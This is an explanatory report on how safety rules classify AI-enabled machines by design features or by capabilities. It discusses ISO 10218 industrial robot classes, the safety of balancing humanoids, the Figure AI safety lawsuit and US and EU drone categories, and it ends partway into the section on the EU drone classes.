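# Design-based and capability-based thresholds for classifying dangerous AI-enabled machines

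## Two ways to decide which machines are dangerous

Lawmakers and technical standards committees write safety rules that divide machines into classes and attach heavier duties to some classes than to others. They need a threshold to separate the machines subject to the extra duties from the rest.

A *design-based threshold* classifies a machine by a physical or construction feature, such as mass, speed, force, shape or type. The 10 kg limit for industrial robots is an example. A *capability-based threshold* classifies a machine by what it and its software can do, which someone has to establish with a test or by defining a function in words. Examples include "drives at least as safely as a person" and a cutoff at some autonomy level, a grade for how much of a task the machine plans and controls without a person.

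The choice between the two hardly mattered when a machine's construction determined what it did. Software made behavior less dependent on construction, and software trained on data has made it less dependent still. Two robots with identical bodies can now behave quite differently, and one robot can behave differently after an overnight update. Most robots in use are still of the older kind. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, count around 5 million industrial robots in use, most of which repeat a single task. They also cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024.

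### Why regulators act before anyone is hurt

A state could forgo classes, let anyone sell any machine, and make the seller pay when one injures somebody. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared this approach with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the danger, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm in full, whether anyone would sue it, and what the system costs to run.

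Knowledge and administrative costs usually favour waiting until an accident happens. A robot maker knows its product better than an official does, and courts cost money only after an accident, whereas inspectors cost money for every machine. Firms' limited ability to pay and the chance that they escape a lawsuit favour acting early. A small start-up can lose no more than its assets, so beyond a certain point further deaths add nothing to what it stands to lose. An injured worker who cannot show what in the software moved the arm may never sue. Shavell concluded that activities with significant hazards to health ought to face direct constraints. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell found that using both methods together generally does better than either alone, because the regulator misjudges risks and the courts miss some wrongdoers.

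The European Union uses both. Its new liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or the safety that the law requires. If a claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury they suffered, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the maker may try to rebut this. So the rules a machine must meet before sale also help decide who wins a lawsuit afterwards.

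The two methods differ in when the law gets its content. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules, which get their content before people act, from standards, which get it afterwards. A weight limit is a rule, while a requirement that a machine be as safe as a person is entitled to expect is a standard. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, illustrates a similar contrast with a police officer, who only has to measure speed if her orders are to ticket everyone driving above 55 miles an hour, but has to use her judgement if they are to "ensure safe driving". Capability-based thresholds can be either rules or standards. An inspector can check "stops short of a person in 999 of 1,000 trials" by counting, but has to judge whether a machine "operates safely".

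The consequences of classifying a machine range from paperwork to prohibition. According to *Classify Your Medical Device*, guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, the agency has sorted about 1,700 generic types of medical device into three classes by risk. All devices must meet general controls, Class II devices must also meet special controls, and Class III devices normally need the agency's approval before they go on sale. In Europe, machinery goes through *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements. Makers can often do this themselves, but some machines on a special list require an outside body. Other regimes require a permit to operate, or ban the machine outright. If a harmless machine is wrongly classified as dangerous, its maker loses some months and a test fee when the rule requires outside testing, but loses the machine's whole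 market when the rule is a ban.

### Intended use, and two meanings of "capability"

The FDA classifies medical devices by risk and by *intended use*, the purpose for which the maker offers the device. A scalpel's intended use is to cut tissue. If the maker adds "for making incisions in the cornea" to the label, the intended use becomes narrower, and the FDA takes that into account when classifying the scalpel, even though the scalpel itself is unchanged. The EU's AI Act also relies on purpose. Article 3 defines an AI system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, as described in the provider's own information.

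A weakness of design-based thresholds is that the manufacturer declares what the machine is for. The European Union's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to plan also for "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning predictable use outside the instructions. For AI, lawmakers gave more weight to the provider's intention in July 2026. In machinery law, a *safety function* is one that reduces a risk and whose failure would raise it, such as stopping when a person comes near. Under a recital (an explanatory clause) in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an AI system fulfils a safety function if the provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. Software intended solely for automation or convenience does not qualify. On that wording, the same program in the same robot arm could fulfil a safety function if one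 firm sells it as collision avoidance, but not if another sells it as a way to work faster.

Design-based and capability-based thresholds avoid this problem because they don't depend on the manufacturer's claims about a machine. But "capability" has two meanings. Engineers often use the word for the most that a machine's body can physically do, such as lift 20 kg, reach 1.5 metres or swing at 2 metres a second. These limits are part of the machine's construction, so a threshold based on any of them is design-based. Capability-based thresholds concern what the *control system*, the software and firmware that govern how a machine moves and acts, can do with that body.

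Under a fixed program, the 20 kg arm lifts crates off a conveyor and puts them on a pallet, along the same path every time. With a different control system and a camera, the same arm, with the same lifting strength, might pick up a pan of boiling water from a stove and swing it over to a table where people are sitting. The body still limits what the machine can do. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI*, a survey of robots that use learned models, that recognising a new cup is not enough to determine how to grip it, and that one arm may be unable to make a motion that another can. Capability therefore depends on both the body and the control system, and a test of the software alone cannot establish it.

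Some figures don't fit neatly into either category. Suppose the arm's motors could move it at 2 metres a second, but the firmware limits it to 0.5. Speed is a physical quantity, yet here the software sets it and an update could change it. A regulator who writes "maximum speed" into a rule has to specify whether that means the speed the motors can reach or the speed the firmware allows.

### Hazard, risk and proxy

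In European machinery law, a *hazard* is "a potential source of injury or damage to health". A *risk* combines the probability of an injury with its severity. A heavy robot arm presents the same hazard in a locked cage as it does beside a worker, but the risk is much higher beside the worker.

When the European Commission decides whether a category of machinery belongs on the stricter list, EU law requires it to consider, where relevant, how severe and how reversible the harm would be, how many people it could affect, how often and for how long they would be near the hazard, and whether they could avoid it. Much of this depends on the room, the people in it and the job, so an inspector cannot learn it by examining the machine alone. Regulators therefore use a *proxy*, something they can measure that tends to correlate with what they care about. For example, a machine's weight is a proxy for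 how badly it would hurt someone if it fell on them.

A test score is also a proxy. Braking on a dry track is used to predict braking on a wet street behind a bus, sometimes poorly. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) describe the reality gap, the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to act as intended in the physical world. A regulator who accepts test results from a simulator faces the same gap.

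Because a proxy is only correlated with harm, a threshold based on one can catch machines that are not dangerous (*over-inclusion*) and miss machines that are (*under-inclusion*). Schauer argues that rules in general have both problems. A minimum driving age of sixteen, for example, keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and allows some reckless adults to drive.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a market has 1,000 machine models, of which 50 are dangerous, and a regulator sends every model above a certain weight for outside testing.

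| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the weight limit | 40 | 200 | 240 |
| Below the weight limit | 10 | 750 | 760 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The limit is over-inclusive because 200 harmless models fall above it, and under-inclusive because 10 dangerous ones fall below it. Five of every six models sent for testing turn out to be harmless. The limit is still useful, because a model above it has about a 17% chance of being dangerous, compared with 5% for a model picked at random and a little over 1% for a model below the limit.

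Whether the weight limit is a good one depends on the cost of testing and the damage done by dangerous models it misses. Suppose a test costs €20,000 and never errs. Testing the 240 heavy models costs €4.8 million, or €120,000 for each dangerous model found. Testing the other 760 as well would cost another €15.2 million and find ten more, at €1.52 million each. If a dangerous model left on the market does more damage than that, the regulator should test every model. If it does less, the weight limit saves more in testing than it loses in damage. A lower limit might catch 48 dangerous models, along with 500 harmless ones. Moving the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the regulator needs a better proxy to reduce both.

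A rule that covers too much also seems easier to correct than one that covers too little. Schauer's example is a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" rule. Admitting a well-behaved guide dog looks like a modest exception, while extending the rule to bears and pigs looks like a larger assertion of authority. He warns that this impression can be misleading, but it still gives regulators some reason to draw the line too wide and grant exemptions, at least where crossing the line leads to a test rather than a ban.

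Now suppose that the makers of 30 light, harmless models release a software update that lets those machines handle knives and hot liquids near people, and that the machines do this badly enough to be dangerous. The update doesn't change their weight, so the limit still catches only 40 models, but 80 are now dangerous. The share it misses has risen from one in five to one in two.

### Learned components

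An update to any software can have that effect, but it is harder to foresee with a *learned component*, a part of the control software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Engineers start with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers, called parameters. They give it examples, such as camera images paired with the arm movements a human operator made in response. They measure how far the function's output is from the operator's movement, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the difference, and repeat this many times. A learned component that chooses the machine's actions from its sensor readings is a *learned policy*. In use, the sensors measure the machine's body and its surroundings, the policy selects an action, a controller turns the action into motor commands, and the cycle repeats with new measurements.

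In an ordinary program, an engineer can point to the line that stops a robot arm when a person comes within half a metre, but a learned component has only arithmetic on its parameters. This causes problems for aviation regulators. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* describes the normal process, in which designers break the requirements for an aircraft down into requirements for each system and part, and trace every one back to the level above. Training breaks those links. It may produce a network with thousands of parameters that nobody can trace to any requirement, and engineers may be unable to identify the ways it could fail. In its *Technical Discipline* description for machine learning, the FAA accepts that safety assurance here "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". The roadmap proposes new methods,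 including extensive stress testing.

It also matters whether the model keeps learning once the machine is in use. The FAA calls a model "learned AI" if its parameters stay fixed in use. Assessors can examine that version and then assess each new one. A model that keeps learning in use, or "learning AI", changes after it is assessed. Nobody can approve every version, so any assurance has to cover the learning process itself, and the FAA treats this as a research topic. European machinery law forbids changes to the machine's settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes made during a learning phase.

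A robot's behaviour can still change after its parameters are frozen. As Gao and colleagues explain, new observations can change its next action, and it may also store records or skills in a memory for later use. Two robots with the same frozen model could therefore respond differently to the same request after a month in different houses.

### What a good threshold needs

A threshold has to be measurable before sale. Few properties are easier to measure than weight, which anyone with a scale can check in a minute. Capability takes longer to measure, especially when failures are rare. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time. At 10,000 movements a day, it makes 100 mistakes. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 movements, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure.

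A threshold should also be *hard to evade*. A 25 kg limit encourages makers to build machines that weigh 24.9 kg. This is harmless if they save the weight by using less steel in the arm, but it makes the machine less safe if they leave out the padding or a stronger brake. Makers can also evade capability tests by tuning the software to the test course, or by submitting a machine with some abilities switched off and switching them on after sale.

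The classification should also be *stable after updates*. A test result applies only to the version tested. The machinery regulation accounts for this in its definition of a "substantial modification", which covers changes "by physical or digital means" that the manufacturer did not plan and that create a new hazard or increase a risk, if the change also calls for certain new protective measures. A machine's weight hardly ever changes with its software, so a weight class is very stable. In the invented market, this was a problem because the class stayed the same when the danger changed. Perlo and colleagues judge current robot regulations ill-suited to highly autonomous systems that keep learning, because such systems challenge the usual methods of testing and assurance.

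Finally, the threshold should be *related to harm*. Capability-based thresholds seem stronger here because a machine hurts people through what it does, but more capability does not always mean more danger. A robot that can pick out a person in a cluttered room can stop in time to avoid hitting them, but it could also use that ability to follow them down a corridor. Unlike a weight limit, a capability-based threshold has to specify which abilities count against a machine and which count in its favour.

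## Industrial robots: limits on weight, speed and force

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO, 2025), now in its third edition, covers the robot on its own. The second part covers the finished installation, meaning the robot, its tool, the objects it handles and the space around it. Both parts apply only in workplaces that exclude the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult.

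The 2011 edition set the same requirements for industrial robots of every size. The stop circuits of a light arm that works beside people without a fence had to meet the same grade as those of a machine that lifts engines. The 2025 edition sorts robots into two classes and sets lower requirements for Class I. The standards specialist Matthias Umbreit writes in IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* that Class I is meant for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and he expects the vast majority of robots to fall in Class II. This is the pattern Schauer described, in which a rule starts out broad and later gains an exemption.

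Nelson Shea (2025), a compliance officer at the robot maker Teradyne Robotics, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that about 160 experts worked on the revision, most of them from industry. If Umbreit is right about how few robots will qualify, the industry members gained only a narrow exemption.

The standard is voluntary, but if European makers follow it, their machines are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. This applies because the European Commission published references to both parts in the EU's Official Journal on 7 September 2026. The listing is under the Machinery Directive, which the new machinery regulation replaces on 20 January 2027.

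### The three limits

A robot belongs to Class I only if it meets all three limits described in *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025). A *manipulator* is the robot's arm, and the *tool centre point* is the reference point at the end of the arm where the tool works.

| Property | Class I limit | How the maker establishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Moving mass per manipulator | 10 kg | Weighing the moving parts, without a fixed base |
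| Speed of the tool centre point | 250 mm/s | Finding the highest speed the hardware can reach |
| Force per manipulator | 50 N | Running a force test set out in the standard |

An arm with 8 kg of moving parts, a top speed of 240 mm/s and a push of 60 newtons (N) is therefore in Class II.

The maker must classify a robot by the most its hardware can do, ignoring any limits imposed by software or safety functions. Firmware limits the arm from the previous section to 0.5 metres a second, but the arm is classified by the 2 metres a second its motors can reach. It would stay in Class II even if the firmware limited it to a very low speed. Taczała, a product manager for industrial robots at Mitsubishi Electric, explains that the classification applies to design parameters.

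A maker who wants a Class I robot has to fit weaker motors. Changing the gears of a strong arm won't help, because halving the speed roughly doubles the force. Together, the force and speed limits cap the mechanical power at the tip of a Class I arm at 12.5 watts (50 N × 0.25 m/s), about what a bright LED bulb draws. The force limit also keeps loads small, since a 5 kg object weighs 49 N.

The maker has to include the base and its fastenings in the robot's weight only if the base moves during use. Ferraro and colleagues expect this rule to put most mobile robots in Class II.

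The speed limit for Class I robots, 250 mm/s at the tip of the arm, is also the maximum for the "reduced speed" setting that the stronger Class II robots must have. A Class II robot depends on a reliable safety function to stay within that limit, while a Class I robot cannot go faster.

These limits make a robot's class very stable when its software is updated. If an engineer replaced a fixed program with a learned policy that chose the worst possible movement at every moment, the arm would still weigh less than 10 kg and push with no more than 50 N, so classifying it doesn't require understanding the policy.

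### From pain to 50 newtons

The force limit comes from research on pain at the Johannes Gutenberg University in Mainz, Germany, which produced its final report in December 2014. The researchers pressed a flat metal surface of 1.4 cm² with rounded edges against different parts of the body to find the pressure at which pain begins. They used pain as a proxy for injury because researchers can't injure people to find the limit, and pain usually starts well before any damage. Ferraro and colleagues report that 50 N is below the onset of pain for every area of the body in the study.

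Whether a push hurts also depends on how much skin it acts on. Pressure is force divided by area, and the standard's calculation assumes a contact area of at least 0.5 cm²:

p = F / A = 50 N / 0.5 cm² = 100 N/cm²

Ferraro and colleagues say this is also below the onset of pain. They consider the 0.5 cm² area conservative because the same force produces a higher pressure on it than on the larger surface in the Mainz experiments.

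The maker establishes the force by measuring how hard the arm can clamp, both downwards and sideways. Clamping happens when an arm presses a worker's hand against a table and keeps pushing. Ferraro and colleagues complain that the standard doesn't clearly define clamping force, and infer that it means the force in the worst *quasi-static contact*, where the trapped person cannot get away. They also found that the text of the test method gives a minimum contact area of 0.5 cm² while a table lists 1 cm², and they ask for clarification. The force limit is 50 N in either case, so the smaller area allows twice the pressure.

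| Contact area | Where the area comes from | Pressure at 50 N |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 cm² | Test surface in the Mainz study | 36 N/cm² |
| 1 cm² | Table in the standard | 50 N/cm² |
| 0.5 cm² | Pressure calculation in the standard | 100 N/cm² |
| 0.01 cm² | A pointed tool with a tip of 1 mm² (invented example) | 5,000 N/cm² |

A force test of this kind covers slow squeezing. The limits on mass and speed are needed for blows, because a moving arm carries energy that it has to lose somewhere when it hits a person. A mass *m* moving at speed *v* has a kinetic energy of ½*mv*², so 10 kg at 0.25 m/s carries 0.31 joules (J). Suppose the arm hits a soft part of the body that resists like a spring with stiffness *k*, and that the person cannot move back. The arm stops when the spring has taken up all the energy, and the force at that moment is

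F = v × √(m × k)

If the body part has a stiffness of 25 N per millimetre, an illustrative value, it compresses by 5 mm and the force peaks at 125 N. That is above 50 N, but the peak lasts only an instant, and the calculation assumes that the full 10 kg contributes to the impact. At 1 metre a second, the peak would be 500 N. Halving the speed halves the peak force, whereas halving the mass reduces it by only about 30%, so a strict speed limit reduces the force of an impact more than a strict weight limit does.

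### How reliable the stop has to be

Makers of Class I robots may build less reliable safety functions. One such function is the *protective stop*, which halts the robot when, for example, a sensor detects that someone has stepped too close. Engineers grade the reliability of safety functions by *performance level* (PL), from a, the lowest, to e. Under ISO 13849-1, the general standard for safety controls, a function at PL b has between 3 and 10 dangerous failures per million hours, and a function at PL d has between 0.1 and 1. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to do its job, but it injures someone only if they need the function before anyone repairs it.

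Class I robots need at least PL b. Class II robots need PL d, as all industrial robots did under the 2011 edition. That edition also required a design in which a single fault would not disable the function. Under the new edition, makers can instead reach PL d with a simpler circuit that tests itself, provided it has fewer than 0.443 dangerous failures per million hours.

In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each run 4,000 hours a year, a stop function at PL b would fail dangerously between 12 and 40 times a year. One that just meets the new figure for PL d would fail dangerously about twice a year. Ferraro and colleagues note that a maker can reach PL b with a single circuit and no monitoring to check that it still works. A broken part could go unnoticed until someone walks up to the robot.

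Allowing a Class I robot to have a stop at performance level (PL) b is reasonable so long as the arm is too weak to hurt anyone when the stop fails. But before the robot is used, a company known as the *system integrator* fits a gripper, welding torch or other tool to the arm, installs the robot and assesses the risks of the whole installation. The second part of ISO 10218 gives the integrator a default performance level for each safety function, including PL d for the protective stop and PL c for the emergency stop. The integrator can depart from these defaults only after a more comprehensive risk assessment, with more paperwork. So a Class I robot with a stop at PL b may well go into an installation where the default is PL d.

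Ferraro and colleagues examine how an integrator could close this gap. If the installation's stop depends on both the robot's stop at PL b and the tool's stop at PL c, and the integrator has no exact failure rates for them, the combined function is rated PL b at most. A higher-rated tool stop does not raise that rating, because the arm will keep moving if its own stop fails. Independent functions can be rated higher. For example, a gripper that must never drop its load can have its own holding function at PL d, whatever the rating of the robot's stop.

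Otherwise somebody has to improve the robot's controls. Whether this is possible depends on how the maker built them. The most basic single-channel design cannot rise above PL b, and one with proven components reaches PL c at best. To reach PL d or PL e, the controls need longer-lasting parts and either self-testing or a second channel. The new edition doesn't specify which design a Class I robot must have, so two robots in the same class may differ greatly in how far an integrator can upgrade them.

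The lower requirement can therefore be a problem in installations where the danger comes from the tool. If an integrator fits a blade to a Class I arm, the stop may fail ten or twenty times as often as the one on a Class II robot, so the stronger robot might be the safer choice. Ferraro and colleagues call for research into when a Class I robot is safer than a Class II robot, and they point out that neither part of the standard identifies which features of a Class I robot would suit it to high-risk work. They also propose adding parameters to the classification so that integrators could recognise some low-risk installations as safe by design and spend less effort assessing them.

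Their proposal would make the class a better proxy for harm, but also less simple. Weight, speed and force are properties of the arm, but the sharpness of the tool and the temperature of the workpiece depend on the job, which a robot maker often does not know in advance.

### Power and force limiting

Robots that are too strong for Class I can still work next to people. ISO no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" because it considers only an application to be collaborative: a particular robot doing a particular job in a particular place. Almost any industrial robot could in principle be used in a collaborative application. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification, used to cover these applications, but ISO has moved most of its requirements into the second part of the standard.

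The new edition recognises three capabilities for working close to people. With hand-guided control, a worker steers the arm by hand. With speed and separation monitoring, the robot tracks its distance from people and stops before it reaches them. With power and force limiting, the robot may touch people, provided the contact doesn't injure them.

An integrator who relies on power and force limiting first works out how the robot and a person could come into contact. The robot's arm might trap a hand or a leg. It might also push a person's upper arm aside and leave the person free to move away, which engineers call *transient contact*. The integrator then compares each case with the standard's limits on pressure and force. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges on tools and workpieces, while force limits matter for broad or padded surfaces such as the robot's arm. Finally, the integrator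 sets the robot's speed and force so that every contact stays within the limits.

A Class I robot may need little work, since its hardware limits could already keep contacts below the thresholds, but Ferraro and colleagues still expect the integrator to carry out the risk assessment. The safety of a Class II robot depends on its settings, so the functions that enforce them must reach PL d.

Power and force limiting is also a way to use a learned policy on a strong arm. The safety function can run separately from the software that chooses the movements and stop the arm if it moves too fast or pushes too hard, whatever the policy commands. The guarantee is weaker than in Class I because it depends on electronics that can fail and settings that somebody can change, but it is much more useful because it allows an arm to lift more than a few kilograms. Under the standard, makers must also give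 integrators instructions for any tests needed after changing parts, or adding optional hardware or software, that can affect the safety functions.

### What the limits leave out

The Class I limits cover what a bare arm can do to a person by pressing on or bumping into them, but not what a tool attached to the arm can do. A 50 N push from a rounded plastic surface is harmless, but the same force is more than enough to drive a knife into someone.

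They also leave out the object in the gripper. The pan of boiling water from the previous section would weigh less than 2 kg with a litre in it, so a Class I arm could tip it over someone's lap without exceeding any of the three limits. The first part of the standard has requirements on temperature and fire, but these concern the robot itself. A robot also needs little force to press another machine's start button, open a valve or push a glass jar off a shelf.

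ISO deals with this by treating the robot as "partly completed machinery" and leaving the rest to the integrator. This works well for a robot that repeats one task, because the integrator can look at the gripper, crates, conveyor and path of the arm, and list what could go wrong. It works less well when a learned policy decides what to pick up and where to take it. The integrator of a general-purpose kitchen robot, for example, would have to consider every object in the kitchen and everything the robot might do with it.

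The standard does not cover kitchens in private homes. According to a catalogue entry, its first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes consumer products, medical robots, military and police robots, and service robots in places open to the public. A regulator could not simply apply the 50 N limit to household robots, because ISO chose it for working adults, and homes also have small children and frail old people in them.

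### Robots that fall when the power goes off

When something goes wrong with an ordinary robot arm, the usual remedy is to cut the power. The motors stop, brakes lock the joints and the arm stays where it is. Engineers call this a *safe state*, a harmless condition the machine can always return to. A two-legged robot has no such state while standing, because its motors make constant small corrections to keep it upright and it falls over when they lose power.

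The fall releases a lot of energy. Consider a robot of 60 kg whose centre of mass drops by 0.8 m:

E = m × g × h = 60 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.8 m ≈ 470 J

The falling humanoid's 470 J is about 1,500 times the 0.31 J of a Class I arm at full speed. This comparison slightly overstates the difference, because an arm also stores energy when it is raised. If the brakes failed on a 10 kg arm and its centre of mass dropped by 0.4 m, it would release 39 J, about a twelfth as much as the humanoid, which can fall merely because it loses power. A person underneath the humanoid would not absorb all 470 J, since much of it would go into the floor and the robot's joints.

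Real humanoids are usually a bit heavier than the one in this example. A study group at IEEE, the engineers' association, collected data on more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies and found an average height of 163 cm and weight of 66 kg (Prather and Keller, 2025, *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*). All but two makers cover their robots in metal alloy, carbon fibre or hard plastic. If a rigid pole 163 cm tall toppled over, its top would hit the ground at almost 7 metres a second, 28 times the Class I speed limit.

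The group warns that a humanoid weighing more than 60 kg could trap anyone beneath it, including toddlers and the elderly, after a catastrophic failure. A cobot, a robot arm meant to work beside people, has to touch someone to hurt them, but a humanoid can injure a bystander it was never meant to touch by tipping over. Prather and Keller find that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still, and they call stability the "critical bottleneck" for humanoids.

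Power and force limiting can keep a humanoid's arms from pressing too hard on a worker, but it doesn't keep the robot's weight from injuring someone if it falls. A stop function that cut power to the legs could make things worse, because the robot has to crouch or kneel to get down gently, which takes another second or two of power, working sensors and working balance software.

ISO is writing a separate standard for such machines, ISO 25785-1. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. They may have any number of legs, wheels or arms.

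This design-based threshold is unusually practical because an inspector could check it by switching the robot off and watching whether it falls. It does not depend on whether the robot looks like a person. A cart that balances on two wheels would be in scope, but a robot with a head and two arms on a broad, heavy wheeled base would not. A definition based on human shape would include the robot and exclude the cart.

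The draft also applies only to industrial workplaces where the public has no access or restricted access. It excludes robots that people ride or wear, robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control, floor-cleaning robots, and anything that flies or swims. It does not cover the hazards of handling dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid, so the robot's load again falls partly outside the standard.

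In June 2026 ISO's catalogue listed the standard as a committee draft, with committee consultation under way. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, published by Novanta, which has staff in the working group, dates the start of the work to July 2025 and describes a three-year timeline. That points to publication around the middle of 2028. In September 2026 the standard was still unpublished, with no date announced, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarises a guide for buyers. None of the five ISO texts relevant to humanoid and legged robots that were checked for the guide had been published. The European machinery regulation will therefore start to apply before makers of walking robots have a dedicated ISO standard to follow.

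According to Novanta, the group aims to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose the technical means. That would move ISO some way from its approach to Class I. Checking an outcome such as "reaches the ground without striking anyone nearby after a motor fails" requires repeated tests, and the result depends on the control system. So a design-based threshold determines which robots the standard covers, but the requirements for those robots are likely to include capability-based ones.

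A software update can matter far more for a balancing robot than for a Class I arm. A bad update to the balance software could make a 66 kg robot fall over in a corridor where the old version would have kept it standing. If the balance software is a learned policy, the learned component prevents the fall, so an outside body may have to assess it. The section on the European Union's list of high-risk machinery covers that question.

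### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Public information on how hard humanoids can hit people is scarce, and some of it comes from a lawsuit against Figure AI, which makes general-purpose humanoids for factories, warehouses and eventually homes. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety, sued it in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns.

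According to the complaint, the F.02 model produced forces in impact tests that were twenty times the pain threshold and more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Futurism also describes an alleged near miss in which a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, just missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the stainless-steel door.

If these claims are accurate, the robot far exceeds the 50 N limit, which ISO set below the threshold of pain. That alone would not make it unusual, since F.02's weight would put it in Class II anyway, and many ordinary industrial robots can kill a person. But those robots usually work behind fences or have reliable functions that limit their force, while Figure wants its humanoids to move among people. Whether the company had such functions and how well they worked matters more for safety than whether the robot can exceed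 the limit.

The complaint also alleges that Figure had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses, and that a safety feature was removed for appearance without the safety team's approval, according to a law firm's summary, DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Gruendel had recommended, among other things, that Figure maintain a certified emergency stop. The company dismissed him on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed written warnings, and gave a "change in direction" as the reason. Under one of the Californian laws he relies on, a court presumes retaliation if a dismissal comes within 90 days of a protected complaint, though the employer can rebut this.

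According to KM Journal, Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his claims are false. The suit was still pending in March 2026 (AllMind AI, *Meet Figure AI*, a summary of CNBC coverage). The force figures therefore remain one side's account. Because the suit is mainly about why Figure fired him, a verdict might not settle how hard the robot could hit.

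## Drones: limits on mass and impact energy

A hovering drone, like a standing humanoid, falls when its motors lose power, and it may fall 100 metres onto someone who doesn't know it is there. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe therefore sort small drones largely by how badly they would injure a person they hit. Both start with mass, which is easy to check, and also use impact energy, which is more directly related to injury.

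A drone's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, so doubling the mass doubles the energy and doubling the speed quadruples it. The European rules include mass limits of 0.25 kg and 0.9 kg and a speed limit of 19 m/s. At that speed, a 0.25 kg drone carries ½ × 0.25 × 19² ≈ 45 J, and a 0.9 kg drone carries about 162 J.

### Flying over people in the United States

The FAA's 2016 rules for drones under 55 lb (25 kg) banned flights over people without a waiver. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems over People* (2021) replaced that ban with four categories of permitted flights. The current text is in the FAA's *Part 107* (2025).

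| Category | What the drone must meet | Energy in joules | Flight over crowds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weighs 0.55 lb (250 g) or less | No limit | Only if it meets remote identification rules |
| 2 | Injures less severely than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds | 15 J | Only if it meets remote identification rules |
| 3 | Injures less severely than a rigid object transferring 25 foot-pounds | 34 J | Never |
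| 4 | Has an airworthiness certificate | No limit | Only if it meets remote identification rules |

Drones in Categories 1 to 3 must also have no exposed rotating parts that would cut skin. A Category 3 drone may fly over people at a closed site if they know about the flight. Elsewhere, it may pass over people but not stay above them.

Instead of an injury limit, Category 4 requires the kind of approval that larger aircraft need, including documented maintenance by qualified people. It does not limit how hard a drone may hit, so safety depends on how rarely one falls on someone.

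Category 1 limits weight instead of impact energy, which lets a pilot check a drone with a kitchen scale but makes the limit under-inclusive. A 250 g drone flying at 19 m/s carries 45 J, more than the Category 3 limit of 34 J. If the drone is rigid, it could therefore injure someone more severely than a Category 3 drone is allowed to, yet nobody has to test it.

### Energy carried and energy transferred

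The injury limits refer to transferred energy because a drone does not pass all its kinetic energy to the person it hits. Some of the energy bends and breaks the drone, and some stays with the drone as it keeps moving.

Suppose a 0.9 kg drone flying at 19 m/s hits a 4.5 kg head that is free to move, and the drone does not bounce off. Because momentum is conserved, the drone and head then move together at a sixth of the drone's original speed. The head has about 23 J of kinetic energy and the drone about 5 J. The remaining 135 J deforms both, and if they behave like springs, the softer one absorbs more of it.

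| The drone's body | Energy deforming the head | Total energy transferred to the head |
|---|---|---|
| Four times softer than the head | 27 J | 50 J |
| As stiff as the head | 68 J | 90 J |
| Completely rigid | 135 J | 158 J |

This crude model leaves out the neck and glancing blows, but it shows how three drones with the same mass and speed can transfer very different amounts of energy. A maker can reduce the transfer with foam, arms that fold on impact, or a battery that breaks away.

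Transferred energy is still an imperfect measure of injury. A padded surface spreads the force over more skin and a longer time, so it may do less damage than a hard corner that transfers the same energy. The American rule allows for this by comparing injuries, so a drone that transfers 14 foot-pounds can qualify for Category 2 if it causes a milder injury than a rigid object transferring 11 foot-pounds would.

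The FAA does not prescribe a particular crash test. The applicant has to show compliance by "test, analysis, or inspection" and submit a detailed description of the procedure. If the FAA accepts the procedure, the applicant can use it to declare that a drone model complies, though the FAA can later withdraw its acceptance. How strict the limits of 11 and 25 foot-pounds are in practice therefore depends on which procedures the FAA accepts. A test that drops the drone flat onto a dummy's shoulder may give a lower result than one that drives a propeller arm into its forehead.

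The rule also lets a drone qualify for more than one category, provided the pilot cannot switch between its modes by accident. A firmware limit on speed or height might therefore put a drone in a lower category. At a fixed mass, cutting the impact speed by a third reduces the energy from 25 foot-pounds to 11. By contrast, the standard for industrial robots classifies an arm by the most its hardware can do, whatever limits its firmware sets.

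### The European classes

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945* (2019) governs how makers build and sell drones, and its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019) governs how people fly them.

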